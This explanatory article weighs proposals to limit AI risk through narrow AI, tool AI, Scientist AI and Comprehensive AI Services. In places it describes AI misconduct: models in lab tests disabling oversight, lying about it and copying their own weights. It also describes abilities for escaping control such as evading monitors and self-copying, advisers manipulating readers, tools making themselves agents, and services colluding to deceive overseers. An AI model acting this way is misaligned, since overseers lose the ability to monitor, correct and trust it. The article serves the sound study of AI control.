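# The proposal to avoid AI risk by building only narrow AI

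## What it would mean to build only narrow AI

Building only narrow AI is one proposal for preventing artificial intelligence from causing a disaster. Its supporters hold that the gravest dangers come from general systems, which can do almost any intellectual task, and that specialised systems could supply most of what people want from the technology. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can speed up medical research, but it cannot write emails, including deceptive ones. Supporters therefore argue that developers should keep building specialised programs, and make them as good as they can, but should not build general AI, at least until somebody knows how to control it.

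Supporters are mostly concerned about loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against human interests and people cannot stop or correct them. Experts disagree about how seriously to take this risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit on AI safety, describes some experts who consider such scenarios implausible and others who think they could end in human extinction. Building only narrow systems would do much more to prevent loss of control than to prevent misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm.

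### Breadth and autonomy

A narrow AI system performs well in one field or on one kind of task and is no use for most others. A chess program is the standard example. General AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, can do most of the intellectual tasks people do. Whether any existing system fully qualifies depends on how strictly one reads "most", but chatbots such as ChatGPT come close. ChatGPT can draft a contract, debug a program or explain a tax rule, though nobody built it specifically for any of those tasks.

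Such chatbots are built on foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term for large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models in ChatGPT, was among the first examples. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions itself. For example, an agent told to book a trip would work through the airline's website on its own, rather than just list the flights and wait.

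Narrow does not mean weak. Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, class both as narrow forms of superintelligence. They follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who allowed for systems that vastly outperform people in one domain and have no application outside it. Nor does narrow mean passive. A self-driving car does a single job and does it without asking, while a chatbot ranges over every subject and, in its plain form, only answers. Breadth and autonomy vary separately, which gives four kinds of system:

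| | Advises, and a person acts | Acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A protein-structure predictor | A self-driving car |
| General | A question-answering chatbot | A general agent that operates a computer |

Autonomy is much easier to add than breadth. Developers turn a chatbot into an agent with scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and affect the world. Scaffolding can't give a protein predictor the ability to draft contracts.

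The line between narrow and general AI is hard to draw exactly. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein predictor, is the favourite example of narrow AI, yet Bengio and colleagues list its third version as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this type to several tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind. Most people would still call it narrow, since all of those tasks lie within molecular biology. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considers two tests that a regulator might apply, the breadth of a model's training data and the breadth of its uses. A model trained on text from across the web would count as more general under the first test than one trained on weather records, because the text covers many economically useful tasks. A language model would count as more general under the second test than a model that only generates music, because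 it has more applications. The paper finds neither test precise enough for a satisfying legal definition. This is a problem for anyone who wants to forbid general AI, though some systems are still clearly narrow and others clearly general.

A more practical confusion arises when a general model is packaged as a narrow tool. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper on AI in policing, Relins and Birks (2026) want officials to classify a tool by the model inside it and ignore the application built around it. A program that only summarises witness statements looks narrow, but if it uses a general language model, it inherits that model's failings. They extend the rule to any chain of programs in which a general model performs even one step. By this standard, much of what companies sell as specialised AI is not narrow.

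### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, whose 2025 plan would forbid general AI, uses the letters of AGI to name three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at the task). An AGI is then a system that has all three. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in its one domain but lacks autonomy and generality. A robotic lawnmower has autonomy but little generality or intelligence. A future self-driving car that drove better than any human would have both autonomy and intelligence, but safety researchers who use the scheme still think it would have almost no risk of escaping control, because all its skill is in driving. On this view, systems with all three properties are the hardest to control.

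Bengio and colleagues' list of the abilities a system would need to escape control includes carrying out long plans despite obstacles, deceiving and persuading people, inferring what people believe, using information about itself and its situation, evading monitoring, and copying itself to other machines. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough, but most of these abilities require a broad system. A program that predicts protein shapes from amino-acid sequences has no representation of its operators or itself, so it has no means of working against them. Autonomy also matters, because a system that only answers questions needs a person to carry out each step, and so does intelligence, because people would be trying to stop the system.

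Narrow systems can still end up with the wrong goals. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent was misaligned, meaning its behaviour conflicted with what its makers intended, but the only harm was a lost game. The case for narrow AI therefore requires only that narrow systems do limited harm when they misbehave.

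The evidence that loss of control needs all three properties is fairly thin. In laboratory tests, models have disabled simulated oversight and then lied about it, and one copied what the experimenters had presented as its own code and weights to a new server. These were general models, which fits the view that breadth is necessary, but general models are also the ones researchers test for such behaviour, so the results hardly prove it. Narrow systems in some fields deserve particular suspicion. A system that only broke into computers would count as narrow, yet its task would involve evading monitors and spreading to new machines. A military system trained to preserve itself raises the same worry.

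If the scheme is roughly right, removing any one of the properties should help. The best-developed versions of the proposal differ in what they remove. Holden Karnofsky's tool AI (2012) gives up autonomy and may keep generality. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (2019) spreads generality across many bounded systems. Aguirre would forbid systems that combine all the properties.

### The argument and its two claims

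Supporters of narrow AI rarely set the argument out in full. Written as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Loss of control requires a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably serve human ends, and developers may well be able to build one before anybody finds out.
3. Narrow systems lack generality, so people can still stop and correct even the very capable ones.
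4. Narrow systems, working with people and with one another, can deliver most of the benefits that people hope to get from AI.
5. Developers and governments can refrain from building general AI and can prevent others from building it.

The proposal's conclusion, that people can avoid the worst risks of AI by building only narrow AI, combines two claims. The safety claim is that a world with only narrow AI would face much less risk from AI. The feasibility claim is that people can keep the world to narrow AI. Evidence for one does not support the other. Even if protein predictors never caused any harm, that would not show that anyone can stop a rival laboratory from training a general model. And if everyone obeyed a treaty against general AI, narrow systems could still be unsafe.

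A general system able to improve itself might outdo any collection of narrow ones, and building many specialised systems may cost more than building a single general one. Supporters can accept both points and still hold the safety claim, because they are comparing narrow AI with a general AI that nobody can control, and they expect the harm from that to outweigh any added benefits. They also think that safer transport, automated production and treatments for most diseases do not require a machine that can do everything. Many of them would drop the restriction if somebody found a provable way to align general AI. The premise about benefits still matters for feasibility, because people are more likely to keep a promise when they give up less by keeping it.

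The feasibility claim has the weaker support. People could do well without general AI, which gives them a reason to hold back, but this is little evidence that every company and state able to build it will hold back. Erler and Müller also raise a technical doubt. They discuss a future in which people consult separate superhuman advisers on morals, money and health, and they leave open whether such narrow systems could coexist stably, because general AI might arrive soon after them. If the methods and hardware behind excellent narrow systems also help people build general ones sooner, success with narrow AI would make restraint harder to keep up.

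### A strong and a weak version

The strong version of the proposal is to build no general AI. A weak version allows general AI only where a narrow system won't do. Relins and Birks defend the weak version for police forces and call it technological parsimony.

Their reasons come from how people build the two kinds of tool. To make a program that matches faces, developers have to decide in advance what counts as a correct match, collect labelled examples and count the errors. This gives them an error rate, which they can break down by ethnicity, gender or age, and because the task stays the same, findings from one police force are useful to the next. There is no agreed standard for whether a general model's summary of a case file is correct. An officer can weigh a risk score against what he or she knows of the case, but can verify a fluent summary only by going through the file, which is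 the work the force had hoped to save. Narrow tools are also slow and expensive to build, so there are few enough of them for auditors to keep up.

Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow tools can be unsafe, and cite the record of such tools in criminal justice as proof. They also expect that in many cases no narrow tool will be available, because the data are missing, the task is too new or the price is too high. In those cases, they say, an agency should write down why it chose a general model. For operational policing, they recommend a pause on general models until researchers have methods and findings good enough to characterise how the models behave there.

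All of this concerns assurance, meaning whether anyone can tell how well a tool works, and it would hold even if there were no risk of losing control of AI. It gives the strong version little support. Feasibility is hardly an obstacle to the weak version, which needs no treaty and can start with one police force. But laboratories would still train general models for the work that narrow tools cannot do, so any risk of losing control of those models would remain.

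### The risks that narrow AI leaves in place

Even a narrow AI system that only advises can help someone who means harm. In the best-known demonstration, from 2022, the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was preparing a talk for an arms control conference on how people might misuse AI in drug discovery. It set its own design software, which normally avoids toxic molecules, to look for them. Within hours, the software had proposed about 40,000 candidates. Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022) published the exercise as a warning to their own field in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Nobody made any of the molecules, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). A later review of cancer-drug design, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, rightly concludes that the exercise showed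 how easily someone can redirect a design tool, but left open how toxic the designs really were.

Concern has since spread to models that design or analyse biological molecules. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports an index that the research institute RAND compiled with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Of 57 leading tools, the assessors rated 13 red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up. Bengio and colleagues report that 61.5% of the high-concern tools were fully open source, so anyone can obtain them. These were leading tools, however, and Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, judge that most biological models pose no substantial risk. They also cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models, fewer than 1.5% of which had any safeguard against misuse.

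Narrowness does make this sort of misuse easier to foresee. General models can pick up dangerous abilities that nobody intended, whereas the developers of a specialised model usually know from the start what it is for. Hanke and colleagues therefore propose that universities, companies and funders review the risks and benefits of a biological model before it is trained, whenever a worrying capability can be expected or the developers plan to use sensitive pathogen data. Such reviews work less well for foundation models in biology, whose abilities are harder to predict. They also have to happen early, because developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights, the numbers that make it work.

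A world without general AI would also lack one possible aid to misuse. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents built on general language models and found that they could carry out the first steps of operating specialist biological software. That could lower the expertise a malicious user needs, though the study did not show that the agents can complete a design. Still, without general agents, specialist tools would stay harder for untrained people to use, and the danger would come mainly from people who already have the training.

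Narrow AI could also cause harm that nobody intends. Erler and Müller expect that superhuman systems in separate domains could by themselves threaten many occupations. Bengio and colleagues describe a passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they are no longer in charge. Large numbers of narrow systems that set prices, grant credit and manage power grids might bring this about without any general system. Narrow programs may also, once connected, cover most of what a general system can do. People were expected to keep control of each program because it lacked breadth, and that reason would not apply to the combined system.

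## Tool AI: systems that advise and do not act

A tool AI works out what someone could do and displays the options, but leaves every action to a person. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tool AI in May 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied how to make superhuman AI "friendly". He criticized the institute for assuming that a general AI would be an agent. This part of the critique circulated separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

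### The argument from Google Maps

Karnofsky's main example is Google Maps. The program scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program plans routes far better than Karnofsky can, but it has no goal that would give it a reason to trick him. It may misread a request and rank the wrong route first, but only by mistake.

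He then generalises by splitting a program into two steps. Tools and agents start with the same calculation, which finds the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. They differ in what happens next:

- A tool reports A in a form the user can understand, together with its likely effects and other actions that would score well.
- An agent carries out A.

If programmers can separate a program's calculation from what follows it, they can choose whether the program acts on the result or only displays it. Karnofsky thought that almost all existing software allowed this. For example, IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its top candidates with their scores instead. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring actions before taking one. If so, a general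 AI could run as a tool, which would be extremely useful and much safer than the same system running as an agent. People could even use it to work out how to build a safe agent.

Karnofsky answered the objections he heard most often. Some people expected a self-improving AI to become an agent, but he replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. Others worried that an AI would take dangerous actions to collect data. He replied that a tool could report what data it needed and why, and that people could hand over parts of the collection as they learned which parts were safe.

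Others told Karnofsky that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. He answered that such a person would ignore the institute's safety theories too, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair point against the institute, but he concedes a lot on feasibility by making it, because somebody still has to prevent other people from building agents and tool AI provides no way to do that.

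People often confuse tool AI with narrow AI, perhaps because Google Maps is both, but Karnofsky explicitly proposed a general AI. According to the wiki entry *Tool AI* on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the debate, the term generally refers to AGI. Most of the well-known objections to tool AI are therefore about general tools.

### How advice could go wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied the same year. He accepted that tool AI might be the right approach, but he thought Karnofsky's plain-English description hid the hard parts. Karnofsky had not explained how the system would understand what the user wants, predict the results of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, or explain the plan to a person.

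Finding good plans is harder than the Google Maps example suggests. Even Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky compared the problem to solving a Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed about 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20. An AI that improved on human solutions to such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs. People would understand much less about such a system than about one that scores a list of roads.

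Explaining a recommendation is harder still. Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a search through billions of move sequences. Similarly, if an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people could not confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold as predicted. An AI instructed to prefer plans that people understand, or explanations that leave them with accurate beliefs, would choose its words by their effect on the reader, so it would already be optimising something in the outside world.

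Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI reports that death is certain and close, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The AI has followed its instructions literally, and it has only given advice.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else its owner has. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the AI into an agent and give it that goal. The plan might do this only as a side effect, or it might get people to keep consulting the AI and following its advice. A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite task and stop would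 not go on to create agents. The reply was that the tool could suggest a plan and stop as instructed, and the plan could still turn it into an agent.

Armstrong's argument mostly fails if the tool is also narrow. A route planner searches only over roads, so it will never suggest turning itself into an agent, however good it becomes. Manipulation is also less of a worry, because a protein predictor, for example, has no model of the person reading its output.

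Yudkowsky's point about checking the answers still applies to narrow tools, since Deep Blue was narrow and nobody could fully follow its reasoning. But the main worry with a narrow tool is that its answer is mistaken, and people can often test that directly. For example, a chemist can test a predicted protein structure by making the protein and seeing how it folds.

### Why people turn tools into agents

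People may also turn tools into agents deliberately. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they will, because agents are more profitable and more intelligent.

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which gives how much faster a whole process becomes when one part of it speeds up. If that part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. As s grows, the parts that did not speed up come to account for most of the time.

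A hypothetical job takes ten hours, five of which are human review. If AI does the other five hours of work ten times faster, the whole job takes five and a half hours, which is only about 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could only double the original speed. If the owner drops the review, however, the job takes half an hour, which is 20 times faster. Before the AI arrived, dropping the review would only have doubled the speed. With the AI, dropping it makes the job 11 times faster than keeping it, so the temptation to drop it grows as the AI improves.

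Review also catches errors, which the example leaves out, and an owner will keep it where an error would do more harm than the delay. But human review can lose its value too, as Gwern shows with "advanced chess", in which people and programs play together. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that programs suggested. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

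Gwern's examples include chess programs and programs that trade shares within microseconds, both of which are narrow. Narrowness therefore does little to keep a person in charge of each action, though it does limit the harm when no one is in charge. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the shift to agents, but expects the pressure for that shift to continue. Rivalry between companies and states adds to the pressure.

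Gwern's argument about intelligence starts from a short proof. An agent can choose to take no action except to communicate, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool, so an agent can do everything a tool can. The best agent therefore matches the best tool where actions do not help, and can do better where they do. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. The proof does not show that the advantage is large, and Gwern grants that someone could accept the proof and still think agents and tools are equally intelligent.

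To show that the advantage is real, Gwern lists ways in which a system learns better by making choices:

- While answering a question, a neural network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on and how much computation to spend.
- During training, it can choose which examples to learn from and how strongly to adjust to each.
- In designing a new network, a system can search for better architectures and settings.
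- In collecting data, it can choose the next experiment in light of the last one. A medical trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need.

These advantages are an argument against a tool that only maps a fixed input to an output. They are a weaker argument against Karnofsky's tool, because he forbade the system to carry out its recommendations, not to make choices within its own calculation. A program can decide which words in a sentence to attend to without acting on the world. The experiments, however, require someone to act. A tool can recommend an experiment and wait for a person to run it, but waiting causes the delay that Amdahl's law describes.

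### Evidence from the market for agents

If Gwern is right, people should increasingly choose systems that act. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) offers some evidence from the software that connects agents to the world. Much of this software uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that appeared in November 2024. A developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which gives an agent access to something such as a calendar, a database or a web browser. Each server offers one or more "tools", functions that an agent can call, such as "send an email". These tools are parts of an agent and are different from tool AI.

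Stein collected public MCP servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of such servers. Filtering left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. It also sorted the servers by whether they give access to a limited environment, such as one company's service, or a general one, such as the whole web. Human experts agreed with the model on 81% of the labels for what a tool does and 72% for generality. To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 servers to monthly download counts.

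Over the 16 months, the share of downloads that went to tools that act rose from 27% to 65%. The share that went to general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers were for servers that can act, for instance by controlling a browser or running any code. Only 36% of published tools act and only 14% are general-purpose, so users disproportionately download the ones that let an agent do almost anything.

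This fits Gwern's prediction, but it is a weak test because everything in the data was made for agents. A chemist who uses a protein predictor, or anyone who asks a chatbot a question, does not appear. The figures show that agents are doing more, but they cannot show that agents are replacing systems that only advise. Downloads also measure installations rather than use, and Stein thinks they may mostly reflect developers trying things out. About 90% of the downloads were for software work.

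The data also do not show how often a person approves an agent's actions, because that depends on how its owner has set it up. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a human intervened. Many users seem not to follow Karnofsky's rule, but still check the agent's work every few steps.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers the best current reply to these objections. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing any goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

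Like Karnofsky's tool, Scientist AI would be general. The 2025 paper treats narrowness as a separate precaution, which developers can apply to agents by restricting their knowledge to one domain. Karnofsky relied on programmers to leave out the step that executes an action, but Bengio's team also wants to prevent goals from forming during training. They think today's language models pick up goals by imitating people, who have goals, and by being rewarded for answers that please human raters, so their design changes both the data and the training.

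*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains the change to the data with the example of an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on that text would learn to repeat the claim. Scientist AI's training data would instead record the true fact that a certain person wrote that the Earth is flat, and the system would have to estimate whether that person was right. It would likewise learn about people's goals as facts about those people.

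With this change to training, the system never receives feedback about what happens in the world after it answers. It learns only to account for a fixed set of data, so training never rewards it for steering anyone. This addresses Yudkowsky's worry about a program that picks its words for their effect.

Some predictions still affect the outcome. An election forecast can change how people vote, and Gwern notes that Google Maps changes the traffic it reports on. The designers would handle this by asking conditional questions, such as how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

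Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical case that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system by accident. They consider all the predictors that training might produce and group them by how well they fit the training objective. They then prove, under stated assumptions, that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

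where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Suppose, purely for illustration, that R is one in a billion and C is a thousand. The probability is then at most one in a million.

The bound is reassuring only if R and C are both small. The team argues that R is small because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which random variation would rarely produce. They argue that C is small because training never rewards harmful consequences. These arguments are plausible, but they are not measurements. The paper also specifies what converting the training data must achieve without giving a finished method for doing it. The result does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

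Bengio's team does not expect everyone to stop building agents, so one use it proposes for Scientist AI is as a guardrail. The guardrail would estimate the chance that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if that chance is too high. This partly answers the economic argument, since an automatic check could be much faster than a human one. But a person no longer decides on each action, so an agent combined with a guardrail is not tool AI in Karnofsky's sense.

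There is little experimental evidence so far. LawZero's *Research* lists no trial of a working Scientist AI. It includes an experiment on existing language models, which could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity and locate the sentence where it happened. This is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is in training, but it does not test the new design. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way and that they plan to test each component at increasing scale. The 2026 paper's guarantee covers only a single predictor, and the paper leaves open whether it would hold for several that interact.

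## Comprehensive AI Services: many bounded systems in place of one general agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which many AI systems, each with a limited job, can together do whatever a general AI could do. Karnofsky's tool AI and Bengio's Scientist AI, by contrast, are both single general systems that leave the acting to somebody else. Drexler wanted to challenge a common picture of advanced AI, in which a single agent rewrites its own code, becomes far more intelligent than people and pursues goals of its own.

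### How the whole becomes general

In Drexler's model, a service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result using bounded resources and time. Examples include a program that translates documents and the vision system in a self-driving car, which serves the car's other parts. A service can be an agent, as long as its task is bounded.

Drexler describes AI research as a set of tasks, such as designing a network, choosing its settings, training it and testing it. If AI can gradually take over human tasks in general, it can take over these too. By 2019, programs were already searching for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define what the programs searched through. Each task that AI takes over speeds up research, which brings the next round of automation sooner. Progress could become very fast without any system modifying itself, because some services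 would improve the methods and others would use those methods to build new systems.

One of the services would develop new services. It would interpret a customer's request, ask for clarification, suggest a design, build and test the system, and later upgrade it. Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres and none exists. The development service would train a new model or connect existing ones, and theatre scheduling would become one more service. Once this works for any task people can describe, the collection as a whole is general, even if no single service is. Drexler equates the "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services with the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

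Larger jobs would need several services in sequence. In Drexler's example of engineering design, one component discusses with the client what to build, and another turns the answer into a technical specification. Others generate, simulate and score candidate designs. People can review the designs that pass, and experience with the finished product helps developers improve the system. No component has the task of improving itself or bringing about some preferred state of the world.

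### A bounded task with unlimited knowledge

A service can draw on broad knowledge to perform a narrow task. A translation program takes in text, outputs a translation and stops. To translate very well, it would need knowledge of chemistry, history, sport and human motives, because people write about all of them. Google trained its translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a single network could handle 12 language pairs. The network represented sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages, which suggests that it learned something about meaning.

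Drexler argues that such knowledge would not make a translator dangerous. Developers would train it for quality and efficiency, so training would tend to remove any computation it spent on other matters. He makes the same point about the components of AI development systems, which he says would have no spare time to think about world domination.

Unlike a protein predictor, a superb translator would know a lot about people, including how they deceive one another, so its safety would depend on whether training had confined that knowledge to translation. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that Drexler's argument covers the most worrying cases. In his 2019 summary of the report, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Shah notes that safety researchers worry mainly about systems that keep learning or planning while in use. Drexler's reassurance works best for a finished product that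 only repeats what it has learned.

In addition to training, Drexler would have several systems propose answers to a question and others look for flaws in them. The systems might collude to deceive people, but he thinks developers can make this very difficult. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is much harder when there are many systems with different training and information, they keep no memory of earlier problems, and any one critic could expose a bad answer. Developers would want varied proposals and critics anyway, because this variety improves the answers.

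### Whether anyone needs a general agent

Drexler argues that general agents offer no compelling value. People want AI to drive a car, design a spacecraft or prove a theorem, and none of these jobs requires every ability. When people need new abilities, the development service would supply them. A general agent would need all the same abilities and a way to coordinate them, in one opaque system that is harder to test. Anyone able to build the agent could more easily use the same technology to build services.

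If Drexler is right, the feasibility claim becomes more plausible, because companies would give up little by not building a general agent. But he expects some people to keep trying, driven by curiosity and the old dream of building a humanlike machine.

Drexler also disputes part of Gwern's argument that competition pushes people out of decisions. He accepts it for fast, tactical decisions, such as firing a defensive missile or trading shares, but he thinks quality matters more than speed in strategy. American nuclear strategy, for example, provides for a very swift counterstrike, but planners have revised it over decades. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one from a short menu. Leaders would gain little by giving up the choice, and would risk getting a decision they did not want.

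Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, is less confident. His *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) describes a chief executive who cannot improve on the strategy one AI recommends or on how another AI carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the chief executive. Its owners may merge the separate systems into one that decides and acts, and give it an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Drexler's argument does show that leaders can keep control without losing much speed, but a leader who always approves the top option has only nominal control.

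### A route to general AI

Drexler's report describes a route to general, superhuman ability, though people often read it as a case for keeping AI narrow. The individual systems on that route need not be narrow either. Anyone who wanted to stay with narrow AI would have to stop the process before the development service could build whatever people asked for.

Drexler lists several risks of going further:

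- A collection of services that can build any AI system can build a dangerous general agent. Drexler expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it.
- Services would give more power to people who want to do harm, though they could also help to detect and stop such people.
- Some services would please the people they harm, as addictive games do.
- Connected services might start to behave like an agent although nobody intended it. Drexler sees no sharp line between agents and other systems, and calls for more research on how to avoid this.

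He mainly hopes that services will arrive before general agents, so that people can use the services to prepare defences. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, questioned this order in the discussion below Shah's summary, asking what would stop people from connecting some services into a general agent, or using services to design one, as soon as they could. The agent would then arrive at about the same time as the services, leaving no time to prepare.

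Dai suggested that someone could take a planning service, strip out the part that makes its plans suitable for people to read, and have machines carry out the plans directly. If asked to cure cancer, this planner might return a plan that causes human extinction. Limiting the planner's own resources would not limit the effects of its plans. Shah replied that the danger would then lie in the plan, where it should be easier to find and fix. But that is true only if someone checks the plan, and in Dai's scenario nobody does. Shah agreed that the point was crucial and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

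### What language models changed

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. When he reviewed his model in 2023, he acknowledged that a single general technology, the large language model, now provided many of these services, including translation, summaries, computer code and answers to medical questions. He still thought his model fitted reality well in the abstract, because developers were adapting general language models to particular jobs through further training and written instructions.

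He did come to think that general agents might be easier to develop than he had believed, and that people would probably develop them. Language models had shown that one system can have a wide range of abilities, which weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services, though he did not think this decisive.

The change matters more than Drexler allows if safety depends on each service having limits. Unlike a program trained only to translate, a language model told to translate can do something else as soon as its instructions change, and Drexler noted that such models can readily play the part of a hostile agent. The limits now lie mostly in the instructions and the surrounding software, and Relins and Birks would not call such a service narrow. Services adapted from the same model may also be too similar for the safeguard against collusion to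 work well, although Drexler thinks further training and different instructions can make them diverse.

### Whether services can compete

Shah expected services to come first, but he thought a single general agent would beat them at most tasks once somebody could build one. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task at once had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from separately designed parts, and robotics seemed to be going the same way. Drexler answers in the report that general ability consists of many tasks rather than one, so nobody can train a system for it all at once. Because these tasks share subtasks, he argues, developers do better to train a system thoroughly on each subtask and reuse the result. Language models count against this answer, since training them mainly to predict text gave them a wide range of abilities.

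Ngo argues that Drexler's services would be hard to make safe individually if they are powerful, and hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent if they are weak. He uses writing his own critique as an example of a task that does not divide easily. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, draw on wide background knowledge and revise the impression as he wrote. He does not see how separate services could share the work of understanding an idea. Many services would also need the same mental abilities, so it may be more efficient to build those abilities once, in a single system.

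An overseer would also have to combine the services for each new task. Ngo thinks it would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning skills and enough time to see long plans through. That sounds a lot like the agent CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary. Ngo guesses Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case the dispute again depends on how well large tasks can be divided into smaller ones.

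Ngo nonetheless accepts something close to the safety claim, since he considers a superintelligence made of services significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent with unbounded goals. He rejects the feasibility claim because he doubts that the world would stay with services. He expects unified agents to overtake them eventually and does not trust global coordination to prevent it.

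### General ability from limited agents

Even if people prevented anyone from building a general system, limited systems might together do what none of them can do alone. Drexler wants this to happen, but the possibility is a serious objection to building only narrow AI. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls the result "patchwork AGI" and argues that general AI may first appear in this form.

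They illustrate the idea with a financial report that four agents write together:

1. Agent A takes charge and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends in the figures.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

A group of specialized agents can produce a financial analysis that no member could produce alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect such groups to spread because a cheap specialist is often good enough, and because standards such as the Model Context Protocol make agents and tools easier to connect. General ability might build up slowly as agents gain skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better way to distribute the work. The group might not need an agent in charge. It could also hire people for narrow or physical tasks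 while setting the objectives itself.

A patchwork AGI would be hard to recognise, because there would be no single system to test and perhaps no clear moment when it arrived. Tomašev and colleagues would look for networks of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members could solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. Another sign would be a stable cluster of agents that exchange large amounts of information.

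All this is a hypothesis, and the agents it concerns are already broad because they are mostly built on general language models. Part of the argument is that single agents are too limited to be general. The paper's evidence is that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. That result dates from 2025 and newer models have surpassed it, which makes it less likely that general ability will appear first in groups.

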